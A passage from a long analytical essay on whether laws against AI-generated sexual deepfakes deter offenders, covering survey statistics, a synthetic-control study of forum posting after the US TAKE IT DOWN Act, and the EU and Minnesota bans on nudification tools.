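The true difference, 0.0045, is only about 1.02 standard errors. A result is usually considered statistically significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. The chance of that here is about 17%, so about five times out of six the researchers would fail to detect the effect of a law that had stopped a quarter of would-be offenders.

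Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The number of people they need in each survey is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the law, and 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. With p₁ = 1.8% and p₂ = 1.35%, n is about 12,000, nearly seven times the largest sample in any of the ten countries. This assumes simple random samples. Weighting a survey to match the population makes its results less precise and, judging by the confidence intervals for Australia and the United States, would raise the required n by about a third, to around 16,000.

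A survey of 1,600 people is better at detecting large effects, with about a 60% chance of detecting the effect of a law that halved offending. So if two such surveys showed no significant difference, that would be some evidence against a large effect but almost none against a moderate one.

Small surveys can also mislead when they show a significant fall. With 1,600 people in each survey, the observed fall would have to be at least 0.86 percentage points to be significant, almost twice the true fall of 0.45. A minister who waited for a significant result and then announced it would overstate the law's effect.

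### What later surveys add

Some newer studies that look like follow-ups to the 2023 survey reuse its data. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports that 22.6% of respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, but it uses the 2023 answers, so it cannot show a change since then.

The closest thing to a second round is the later survey by Umbach, Henry and others, discussed above for its findings on motives. Hedrih reports that 3.2% of respondents had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes. The rate was 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. Another 1.4% of respondents had done so with digitally altered images that did not involve AI. The American rate is the same as in 2023, and the Australian rate is 1.1 points higher.

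The two surveys measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the new laws achieved nothing. The newer survey counted photographs as well as videos, which should raise the rate even if behaviour stayed the same. It also used another company's panel, whose members may answer more candidly or more carelessly than those of the first. Like the older survey, it covered everything since the respondent turned 18, so it can include acts from before the laws.

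The survey may also have been done too early to measure behaviour under these laws. RMIT University's project description, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, dates the project to 2024. Respondents may have answered before Australia's federal offence began that September, and probably did so before the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. Because the paper came out in 2026, readers could easily assume that both laws were in force when the survey was done.

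The high British rate is also weak evidence about the effect of British law. The gap between 6.1% and 2.6% is too large to be chance, but the comparison has all the weaknesses of the earlier ranking. This survey's gender result is similarly puzzling, since people reported sharing deepfakes of men more often than of women (56% against 41%). Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, found that people in the same sample were still unfamiliar with the technology. They strongly condemned its abuse, but judged images made only for private use less harshly than images meant for distribution. People who think that way may find it easier to admit to making an image than to sharing one.

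Surveys of American teenagers come nearer to a before-and-after comparison. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes and Young People* (2025), published two months before Congress passed the federal act, reports a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. The figure cited earlier, that 6% of teenagers had been targeted, comes from this survey. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports a survey of 1,003 children aged 9 to 17, carried out between 12 November and 1 December 2025, about six months after the act took effect. The figure for teenagers in that survey was 4%, according to Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm*.

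The fall of a third more likely reflects differences between the two samples than deterrence, though the questions were fairly similar. If each survey included about 600 teenagers, a gap this large would appear about one time in nine even if nothing had changed. Both questions also seem to cover anything that had ever happened to the teenager, and most of those in the second survey were already teenagers before the act, so they should still have reported earlier abuse. Even perfect deterrence over six months should therefore have produced a smaller drop. Federal law had also long treated many sexual images of children as child abuse material, so the act changed less for this age group than for adults.

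Other surveys asked young people about people they know, and the results seem to show a growing problem. In 2023, 11% of the 1,040 children in Thorn's annual survey said that other children they knew had used AI to make nudes of their peers. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* reported that in 2026 nearly one in five American teenagers said they had made fake nudes or other sexualised AI images, or knew someone who had. Part of the increase may be real, but the newer question covers a wider range of images and includes the teenager's own conduct. The newer survey also included only 13- to 17-year-olds, while Thorn's sample began at nine.

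Questions about acquaintances also count the same offender many times. If one boy fakes pictures of a classmate and the whole school hears about it, hundreds of pupils can truthfully say they know someone who did it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) found that 21% of American teachers said such images had circulated in their school during the previous school year. That could mean that a fifth of schools had one offender each, or that they had dozens each.

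British and Australian surveys have not yet filled the gap. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* describes a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. About a quarter agreed with, or felt neutral about, making, viewing, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes without consent. NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports that almost one in six had made a deepfake or would make one in future. That figure includes jokes and political videos, and people who had only said they might make one, so it is not a rate of perpetration.

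ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* draws on a survey of 1,894 people in Australia aged 16 to 18. It found that AI was involved in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse. EducationHQ's *AI has entered online child sexual victimisation space* reports that at least one young person in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. This was the first national measurement of its kind, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, but it could become a useful baseline if someone repeats the survey.

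None of these surveys used the same questions to measure perpetration in comparable groups in one country before and after a law took effect. Until one does, survey evidence cannot show whether any of the misuse offences has worked.

### A survey that could detect an effect

A better study would cover the past 12 months instead of a whole adult life, and would repeat the same questions every year, starting before the law was introduced. It would measure making, sharing and threatening separately, and include photographs, so that the answers could be matched to what the law in each place forbids. It would also measure whether people know the law and how likely they think punishment is. If offending did not fall, those answers would help show whether people did not know about the offence or knew and did not care.

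It would also need a comparison group, because the tools keep improving and offending might rise everywhere. Researchers could compare the change in a place that passes a law with the change in a similar place that does not:

effect of the law = (rate after − rate before, with the law) − (rate after − rate before, without it)

Suppose the offending rate rises from 1.8% to 2.0% in a state with the law and from 1.8% to 2.6% in a state without it. The estimated effect of the law is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 percentage points. The law would have prevented a good deal of offending, even though offending rose after it passed. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the law, the rate would have changed by the same amount in both states. Researchers can check that assumption only if they have several years of earlier data.

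Researchers could test for deterrence by comparing American states. The federal act covers publishing and threatening everywhere, but only some states punish making an image that nobody else sees, and more may do so at different times. Researchers could also repeat the 2023 survey in Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, which must criminalise sharing by 2027 under a European Union directive. Denmark is also a member, but it has an opt-out from criminal-law measures of this kind. Asking the same questions again in the five countries would produce figures with matching definitions. But their average rate was only about 0.6%, so a repeat of the same size, with all 8,268 respondents combined, would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a fall of a quarter in that rate.

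Questions about a single year fit the law better, but fewer respondents will have offended in that time. If 0.5% of adults offend in a given year, which is only a guess, detecting a fall of a quarter would take about 44,000 people in each survey. Adding a comparison group doubles both the number of people needed in each survey and the number of surveys, bringing the total to about 350,000 interviews, which no one is likely to pay for.

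Surveying only young men, the group most likely to offend, would be much cheaper. If 8% of them offended each year (another guess), researchers could detect a fall to 6% with about 2,600 respondents in each survey, or about 5,100 with a comparison group. Such a study would miss older offenders, but it would cover many of the curious first-time users who seem easiest to deter.

Governments could also add questions to surveys they already run. Digital Today reports that South Korea's 2025 survey of online abuse reached 16,817 people, including 9,296 school pupils, and the government publishes comparisons with the previous year. If 1.8% of that whole sample reported committing an offence one year, a survey of the same size would have about a 90% chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in that rate the next year, before allowing for weighting. The published results for 2025 cover online abuse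 in general and give no separate rate for making sexual deepfakes.

A harder problem is that a new law could change what people admit as well as what they do. Someone who admitted making a fake nude in 2023 might deny it once it was a crime, so the law would seem to work even if nobody had stopped. One standard remedy is to have each respondent toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. Researchers can still work out the overall rate, but they can't tell whether any individual "yes" is an admission. For conduct as rare as this, the extra "yes" answers add so much noise that the survey would need more than 50 times as many people as one that asked directly.

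Asking about victimisation as well would be more practical, since victims have no such reason to hide what happened. Their answers have the opposite bias, because publicity about a new law leads people to look for images of themselves. Some victims also never find out. If admitted offending and reported victimisation both fell by similar amounts in places with the new law but not elsewhere, it would be hard to explain the falls by either bias. Researchers could also compare the answers with behaviour they can measure without asking anyone, such as the number of posts on abuse forums before and after a law takes effect.

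## What happened to posting and requests after new laws passed

Posts on a public forum are dated, so researchers can compare activity before and after a law without relying on users to report their own behaviour. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, does this for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They found that posting in several categories linked to synthetic intimate imagery rose after the House of Representatives passed the bill, and concluded that for many users "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". The rise looks real, but it is much harder to tell whether the law slowed it, caused it or had no effect on it.

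### Two shocks within a week

The House passed the bill on 28 April 2025. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote as the point when the law became all but certain. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest known sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Its operators posted a notice saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Journalists suggested a connection with the vote, but nobody has confirmed one. The two events were too close together to estimate their effects separately, so the researchers studied them as a single "compound intervention".

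The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three sites that stayed open, two of which they don't name. Website A is a large forum with a section for AI fakes, where most threads are each about one person. Website B is an image board where users tag their uploads, and the relevant tags are "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". The third site is 4chan, an anonymous, lightly moderated message board with a section for requests to find or make sexual images. On Websites A and B, the researchers also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

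### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Comparing posts before and after the vote would be misleading if a whole site was growing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used the synthetic control method, which combines other categories on the same site into a comparison for the deepfake category.

They first collected weekly counts for ordinary pornographic categories, which the new law should affect much less. They then gave each category a weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, and the researchers chose them so that the weighted mix matched the deepfake category as closely as possible in the weeks before the vote. Finally, they kept the weights fixed and calculated the mix for the weeks after it:

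expected posts in week t = w₁ × posts in category 1 + w₂ × posts in category 2 + …

gap in week t = actual posts − expected posts

Suppose a deepfake section had 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before a law. One ordinary category had 80, 100 and 120, and another had 120 every week. An equal mix of the two matches the deepfake section in all three weeks. If the ordinary categories have 140 and 130 posts in the week after the law, the mix predicts 135 for the deepfake section. If that section gets 175, the estimated effect is 40 extra posts. Comparing 175 with the previous week's 120 would overstate the effect as 55, because it ignores the growth of the rest of the site.

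The method assumes that, without the vote and the closure, the deepfake category would have kept following the mix. Nobody can check this assumption directly. Anything else that affected deepfakes but not ordinary pornography after April 2025 would also affect the gap.

### The increases

The gaps below are weekly averages over the 23 weeks after the vote. The last three columns come from the placebo tests explained further down.

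| Site and category | What was counted | Average weekly gap | Error ratio | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI fakes | Posts | +737 | 79.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, AI fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 25.8 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 68.0 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 15.4 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
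| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 6.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 27.1 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 43.4 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases on Website A and 4chan were large relative to average weekly posting. Over the study, Website A's section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week, Website B's "AI-generated" tag about 900, and 4chan's request board about 10,000.

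Website A gives the clearest measure of synthetic intimate imagery because its section has rules about what belongs there and its threads are mostly about real, named people. Website B is harder to interpret. Posts tagged "AI-generated" grew, but that tag covers anything made with AI tools, which can include sexual images of people who do not exist, and those images do not wrong anyone in the way these laws address. The "Fakes" tag most clearly depicts real people, since it is for images altered to look like someone else, and posts there did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also warn that users may have changed how they tag posts, perhaps avoiding "Fakes" or "Celebrities" once those labels seemed risky.

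The researchers read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the 4chan request board and classified 86.1% as requests for synthetic intimate imagery. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

That percentage applies to the first post in each thread, but the 3,294 extra posts include replies. The board averaged nearly 12 posts per thread. If that ratio held for the extra posts, they amounted to about 280 more threads a week, of which around 240 would have opened with a request for a synthetic image. That is still a lot of requests for fakes of women the posters know, but far fewer than 3,294. The sample also covers the whole study period, so it cannot show whether such requests became a larger share of the board after the vote. Comparing opening posts from before and after 28 April would show this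 and take fairly little work.

### Testing whether the gaps could be chance

No weighted mix follows a category perfectly, and some gap will open by luck. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore ran placebo tests. They pretended that each ordinary category was the one the law had targeted, built a mix for it from the others, and measured how badly the mix fitted before and after the vote:

error ratio = average squared gap after the vote / average squared gap before it

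Website A's deepfake posts had a ratio of 79.1, so the typical gap was about nine times as large after the vote as before (the square root of 79.1 is about 9). None of the 26 ordinary categories in the test had a higher ratio. If the deepfake section were no different from the others, it would have the highest ratio by chance one time in 27, which is a p-value of 0.037.

The test is necessary because even large changes can be fairly normal for a site. On Website B, the typical gap for the "Celebrities" tag grew about fivefold, but seven of the other 47 categories had even higher ratios.

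On 4chan, the researchers had only nine comparison boards left after discarding those with too little activity or a poor match. Ranking first out of ten gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest this test could produce however many requests people posted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call the increase significant because it reached this minimum, but it does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Meeting that threshold would take at least 20 boards, and 4chan has only 13 adult boards. The increase is so large that it may well be genuine, but this test gives only weak support for it.

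A low p-value also does not identify the cause. It means that the deepfake category followed an unusual pattern compared with other pornography, and the release of a much better image generator that spring would have had the same effect.

### What else could have raised the numbers

Posting on Website A began to diverge from the mix in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, so the vote can't explain the start of the change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis from 16 March, the deadline for websites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the error ratio rose from 79 to 635. They suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, and argue that the main effect is robust.

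The check supports the claim that posting rose, whichever date one picks. It gives much weaker support to the claim that legislation caused the rise, because it shows that posting was already increasing before the event whose effect it is supposed to measure. It is also unclear why people who expected a ban would post more, unless they were leaving other sites or hurrying to share images while they could.

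Better AI tools are a simpler explanation for at least part of the rise. They make synthetic images easier to produce but leave most other pornography unchanged, so a comparison with ordinary categories does not control for their effect. AI-generated pornography of invented adults would be a better comparison, because it is made with the same tools but involves no real victim. If fakes of real people grew more slowly than this category, that would suggest deterrence.

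News coverage of the bill may also have introduced some people to the technology. The gap on Website A therefore combines several effects:

gap = posts by people from the closed site + growth from better tools and publicity − posts deterred by the law

The study measured one number, the gap of 737 posts a week, and three others are unknown. The gap is consistent with the law deterring nobody, and equally consistent with the other causes adding 1,000 posts a week and the law preventing 263.

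Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the results mainly as displacement, the movement of activity from the closed site to others, but by their own figures MrDeepfakes seems to have had too few regular contributors to account for the whole increase. Over its seven years, the site had 48,734 posts from 1,880 people who contributed images or videos. That is about 130 posts a week, though the rate was probably higher near the end. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, and about 2,560 extra newly active contributors over the 23 weeks. Some of these contributors may have been counted twice after a two-month break, and others may have watched videos on MrDeepfakes without ever posting.

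Growth on three surviving sites also does not measure the total change in posting. A full count would subtract what disappeared with MrDeepfakes and add activity on unmonitored sites and in unmonitored private chats. Public posting probably did not fall overall, because the closed site's weekly output was small next to the gains elsewhere. But the closure also removed a library built up over years, and counts of new posts don't measure how many people had been watching the old ones.

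Other events also complicate the comparison. An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so its users were only just returning when the House voted, and the request board may simply have recovered faster than the others. Civitai, a large repository of user-made image models, removed models of real people in May. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also covers real intimate images, so it could have discouraged posts in some comparison categories, such as "Voyeur" on Website B. That would lower the prediction and make the rise in AI images look bigger than it was.

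### Whether users knew about the law and ignored it

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's main evidence that users knew about the law is the early rise on Website A, which could have other causes. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an analysis of 282,154 comments posted on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Some users there clearly knew about the act. In October, one asked what had come of it and whether anyone had been arrested for their posts. Another answered no, and added that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes on many platforms every day.

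The person answering judged the risk by what others were getting away with. The FBI had arrested James Strahler by then, but this user had evidently not heard about it and was ignoring a threat they did not believe.

Another user misunderstood the law, telling the board in August 2025 that Britain still allowed AI pornography of celebrities. Medeiros and colleagues present the comment as someone spotting a gap in the legislation. England and Wales did not criminalise making such images until February 2026, but sharing them without consent had been an offence there since January 2024. Users who swap legal advice on a board can give each other false reassurance as well as raise awareness of the law.

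Some users changed their habits to reduce their legal risk, as the Australian offender did when he avoided traceable photographs. A few long-standing members moved to encrypted private groups and gave American legislation as a reason. One wrote that sharing there "isn't technically covered in the law". Another user explained that a prolific creator limited how he distributed his work because he was American. These changes may be little comfort to the women in the images. They also make counts of public posts harder to interpret, because a move into private groups would look like a fall in offending.

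These are a few comments from a very large collection. The study does not estimate how many users knew about the law or changed their behaviour because of it, and anyone who stopped visiting the board after the vote would not appear in the study.

The act also does not cover much of what people do on these forums. Medeiros and colleagues point out that it does not apply to requesting images or teaching others to make them. An American who asks on 4chan for a fake nude of a colleague commits no offence under the act, although someone who publishes the result might. The largest increase that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found was therefore on a board full of requests that the new law did not forbid. England's newer offence covers requests, but 4chan's anonymity would make it hard to tell which came from England.

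There was also very little enforcement during this period. The criminal offences took effect on 19 May 2025, three weeks into the 23-week study, and no court convicted anyone under them before the study ended in September. Platforms did not have to remove images on request until a year after the offences took effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on any of the three sites. Website A appears to have no process for requesting them and to run on servers connected with Belize. 4chan threads disappear within days, so a removal may come too late to matter.

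A duty backed by penalties could have a different effect. Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that X took down AI-generated nudes far faster when the complaint relied on copyright law than when it relied on X's own rules. A platform that ignores the new American duty risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. That risk may influence X more than Website A, which may not have a US business to protect.

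So the study measures how users responded to the announcement of a law that had hardly been enforced. The announcement is unlikely to have immediately deterred most people who post deepfakes on these sites, because other causes of growth would have had to be enormous to hide the drop. A moderate effect remains possible, as does a larger one after arrests and prison sentences. Repeating the analysis around Strahler's sentencing in September 2026 would better test whether punishment deters these users.

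### The 2018 laws on sex advertising

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their findings with events in 2018, when the US Congress passed two linked bills against online sex trafficking, FOSTA and SESTA. Two weeks later, two large platforms for sex advertising had stopped operating. They cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found that the bills and closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or on violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased significantly on offshore sites beyond the reach of US law.

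The two cases are alike in that a law and the loss of major sites came almost together, and activity grew elsewhere. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, so this community had moved before. But the 2018 bills were aimed mainly at websites, while the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to the person who posts. People who advertise sexual services also depend on the advertisements for their income, so they have a much stronger reason to find a new site than someone curious about fake nudes. The parallel is therefore better evidence about what happens when a site closes than about whether users fear prosecution.

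Zeng and colleagues also looked at harm away from the websites, but the deepfake study does not. An equivalent measure for deepfakes could count the victims who come forward or the schools dealing with cases, using the same method before and after the law.

### Older laws against sharing real intimate images

Laws against sharing real intimate images without consent should provide better evidence, because they are older and there are more of them. American states began passing them in the early 2010s, and 48 had done so by 2023. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate the laws' effects. But no published study appears to have compared how often people shared such images before and after a law passed, using this method or any other with a credible control group.

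*Exploring the Effectiveness of Legislation Combating Digital Non-consensual Sexually Explicit Image Distribution* (Cole and Cole, 2022) examined American court cases to see how prosecutors used the state laws and what happened to victims. It found little variety in the statutes that prosecutors relied on, and similarities with rape prosecutions, which often end badly for victims. This evidence shows how the laws work in court but cannot show how many people they deter.

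Police figures are easier to find, but police do not usually record an act as a crime until the law makes it one, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Later counts depend on both how many offences people commit and how many are reported. In Scotland, recorded crimes of sharing or threatening to share an intimate image rose from 411 to 596 in 2018–19, according to The Ferret, and police solved 44.5% of them. Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026) reports that forces in England and Wales recorded 21,905 intimate image offences between July 2021 and February 2026. That is about 390 a month, but nobody knows how many of these acts there would have been without the laws.

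The South Korean figures are open to the same doubts. The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025) reports that police accused 556 teenagers of deepfake sex crimes in the first eight months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, but the October 2024 reform had widened the offence, which may explain some of the rise. Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* reports that police had earlier credited their arrests with slowing cases from a peak of more than 17 a day, though fading publicity could also explain the slowdown.

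A comparison between countries offers weak evidence of deterrence. Shultz, in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched about two dozen deepfake sites for the names of roughly 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. Legislators were less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against the abuse. Shultz takes this as a sign of a mild deterrent effect, but the results are preliminary, and only dozens of names appeared. The difference could also reflect how famous each country's politicians are abroad and which languages the sites' users read. A law in the victim's country may not deter an offender who lives elsewhere. The ten-country survey of perpetration found the opposite pattern, and neither comparison shows what changed when a country passed its law.

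Researchers have the same trouble with child sexual abuse material, although countries have punished those offences for much longer. *Criminal justice responses to child sexual abuse material offending*, a systematic review published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, started with 20,820 records and found eight studies that evaluated the impact of a criminal justice measure well enough to include. Six concerned policing and two the courts.

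Research on school bullying laws shows that better studies are possible. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers* (Rees, Sabia and Kumpas, 2020) compared American states that passed anti-bullying laws at different times. It found that the laws reduced bullying and depression, and linked them to a 13% to 16% fall in suicides among girls aged 14 to 18. Those laws mostly work by requiring schools to act, so the result does not show that threatening teenagers with prosecution would help. But the study could use outcomes such as suicide, which officials record whether or not a state has an anti-bullying law. Hardly anyone was collecting comparable figures on image-based sexual abuse before laws against it passed.

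## What laws require of those who build and supply the tools

Laws that place duties on developers follow similar reasoning to anti-bullying laws that rely on schools to supervise their pupils. A single company may supply an image tool to millions of people, and it can limit what the tool does before anyone misuses it. The narrowest developer laws ban tools made for nudification. Some also cover general image generators that people can use for the same purpose, and the broadest require AI developers to manage risk across everything they release.

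### Bans on tools made for nudification

The clearest example of a narrow ban is the offence in England and Wales of making or supplying such a tool, in force since June 2026. Because this is a criminal offence, the police have to identify a supplier and prosecutors have to prove the case in court, as they would against a user.

A ban on purpose-built tools is easy to apply to a website that advertises fake nudes, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that can also make them, because its supplier can truthfully say that it has other purposes. The Online Safety Act does not cover all such chatbots. Parliament designed its duties mainly for search engines and for services where users see each other's content, and a chatbot that replies to one person in private may be neither. After the Grok controversy, the British government promised in February 2026 to bring all AI chatbots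 under the act's duties on illegal content.

European Union law had a similar gap. Its Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, so the European Commission could use it to investigate X over Grok. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that a separate nudification app may fall outside the act.

### The European Union's ban

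The EU dealt with this by adding a ban to its AI Act, which regulates AI products sold or used in the Union. The Commission had not asked for one. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council, which represents the member governments, added the ban to a package of amendments in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one at the same time. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

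The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems. The ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has consented. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must apply to that particular use of the person's likeness. A parallel clause covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

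On its own, this wording would outlaw almost any capable image generator, since most could produce such a picture if nothing stopped them. A further paragraph therefore limits when a supplier breaks the law:

breach = intended for this purpose, OR (foreseeable and reproducible result AND inadequate safeguards)

The first half of the ban covers nudification apps, which are prohibited because of their purpose. The second half covers general tools such as Grok. It applies only if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get the prohibited images from the system "without requiring significant technical modification" and the supplier has failed to put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A company therefore does not break the law merely by building a model that can produce such images.

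According to the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art, and the supplier should be able to show that they prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The supplier must also allow for predictable attempts to get round the safeguards and correct any misuse it observes or that people report. This standard will rise as the technology improves, so protections that were adequate in 2026 may not be a few years later. Companies had to start complying without final guidance, because the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

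A tool made to produce nude images of real people can still be lawful, but its supplier needs a reliable way to obtain and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Having the user tick a box is not enough, because that records only the user's claim that the person consented.

The ban leaves out some images that victims may find humiliating. It does not cover a realistic edit that puts a woman in a bikini if her intimate parts stay covered and she is not shown in sexual activity. It also does not cover captioning or sharpening an existing nude photograph, since neither makes the person more exposed. Cartoons, clothes try-on apps that expose nothing, and medical simulations with the patient's consent are excluded too. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had welcomed the ban but asked legislators to keep legitimate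 uses out of it. The final exclusions largely do this, but they leave some degrading edits to other laws.

### Who is liable, and for how much

The AI Act places most of the responsibility on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under their own name. The operator of a nudification app is therefore a provider even if the app is only an interface to somebody else's model. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers providers outside the EU if they supply the EU market.

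Users are liable only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so a designer whose software produces a nude by accident has not broken the ban. The act calls users "deployers" and excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". A man who fakes a nude of a colleague at home is therefore probably not covered, although the company that supplied the app is. His conduct falls to member states' criminal law, and the EU's 2024 directive only requires them to criminalise sharing. In some member states, it could therefore be illegal to supply the app but legal to use it privately.

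The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two amounts applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €70 million, while a small nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €140,000.

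The lower limit protects start-ups from a ruinous penalty, but it weakens deterrence for the businesses the ban most obviously targets. If a business with a turnover of €2 million had a 50% chance of receiving the maximum fine in a year, its expected fine would be €70,000, or 3.5% of turnover. A profitable operator might treat that as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the product should matter more to such a business than the fine.

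### Minnesota's ban and the free-speech challenge

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, reaches general tools more directly. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part not visible in an identifiable person's original photo, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A company can owe a civil penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the state Senate passed the bill unanimously and that all but one member of the House supported it.

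A state has a practical reason to regulate the tool, since a supplier, unlike the police, can block an image before it exists. A civil penalty on the supplier also lets the state act without prosecuting a 15-year-old user.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, and the US Justice Department supported its challenge. The case, *xAI v. Ellison*, turns on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. American courts generally treat images as speech, and they are especially suspicious of a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state normally has to show that such a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A court can also strike down an "overbroad" law, meaning one that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech along with the harmful kind.

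xAI called the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The prohibition, as Reuters describes it, depends on what the image shows, and that description contains no exception for consent. Read literally, it would stop a company from letting an adult turn a clothed photo of herself into a nude portrait, or an artist do the same with a willing model. Neither picture wrongs anyone in the way that a fake made without consent does. Masnick is among the critics who think this part of xAI's case is good.

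Critics of tool bans also worry that companies will block more speech than the law forbids. A supplier that faces a large penalty for a prohibited image, and none for blocking a lawful one, has a strong incentive to refuse any doubtful request. This is a serious objection to a ban without a reasonableness test, but a weaker one to banning a website whose only purpose is generating fake nudes of strangers.

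The objection is also weaker against the EU's ban. EU legislators answered it in the regulation, arguing that the restriction is justified because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, exempts consensual images, and requires only reasonable safeguards for general tools. The ban would still apply to a realistic nude satire of a politician. But European courts weigh free expression against dignity and privacy, so such a ban is more likely to be upheld there than in the United States.

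A district judge refused to block Minnesota's law on 4 September. On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the region suspended enforcement of the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear which of xAI's arguments, if any, persuaded the judges. Companies had to comply for only two months, so Minnesota is a poor test of whether such laws work.

### Broad duties on AI developers

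Some duties apply to developers whether or not their products involve intimate images. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how the makers of the most capable models can meet their duties on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from these models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes one of the code's commitments, under which a company must assign four internal roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

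Such rules could make a company notice a problem earlier, and they work for harms no legislator has thought of yet. But assigning a manager to a risk does not itself stop a model from producing a fake nude. The rules are also only loosely related to synthetic intimate imagery, since they address large-scale harm from the most capable models, while a nudification app can run on an old or less capable one.

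Another broad EU duty requires suppliers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read. Jarovsky notes that suppliers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A mark could help a platform recognise and remove a fake, or help a victim prove that a picture is not real. But it does not stop someone from making the image, and a victim's classmates may laugh at it even if software can tell that it is fake.

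### What safeguards can and cannot stop

The EU regulation gives examples of safeguards but does not require a fixed set. The main types apply at different stages, from training the model to responding to misuse after release.

| Safeguard | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Make a model worse at producing realistic nudity | Stop someone from teaching the model this later |
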